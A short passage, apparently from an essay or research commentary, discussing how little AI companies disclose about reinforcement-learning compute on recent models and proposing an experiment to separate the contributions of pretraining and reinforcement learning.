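Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how much computation it used for reinforcement learning on its latest models, which tasks the training included or where the rewards came from. It is also unclear whether the training used learned value functions, or world models of the kind that Silver and Sutton recommend. These gaps make it harder to judge how much credit reinforcement learning deserves.

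Khatri and colleagues cite company statements that the computation used for reinforcement learning grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. The companies presumably increased it because it improved their models. But they also changed the pretrained models, the data and the surrounding software, so the improvement from one release to the next can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

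The most informative experiment would be to train copies of one pretrained model with different amounts of reinforcement learning, then test them on tasks unlike those they had practised. Repeating this with weaker and stronger pretrained models would show how much pretraining and reinforcement learning each contribute to the breadth of a model's abilities. The leading companies have the models and computers to do this, but outside researchers can do it only with open models that are smaller or less capable.
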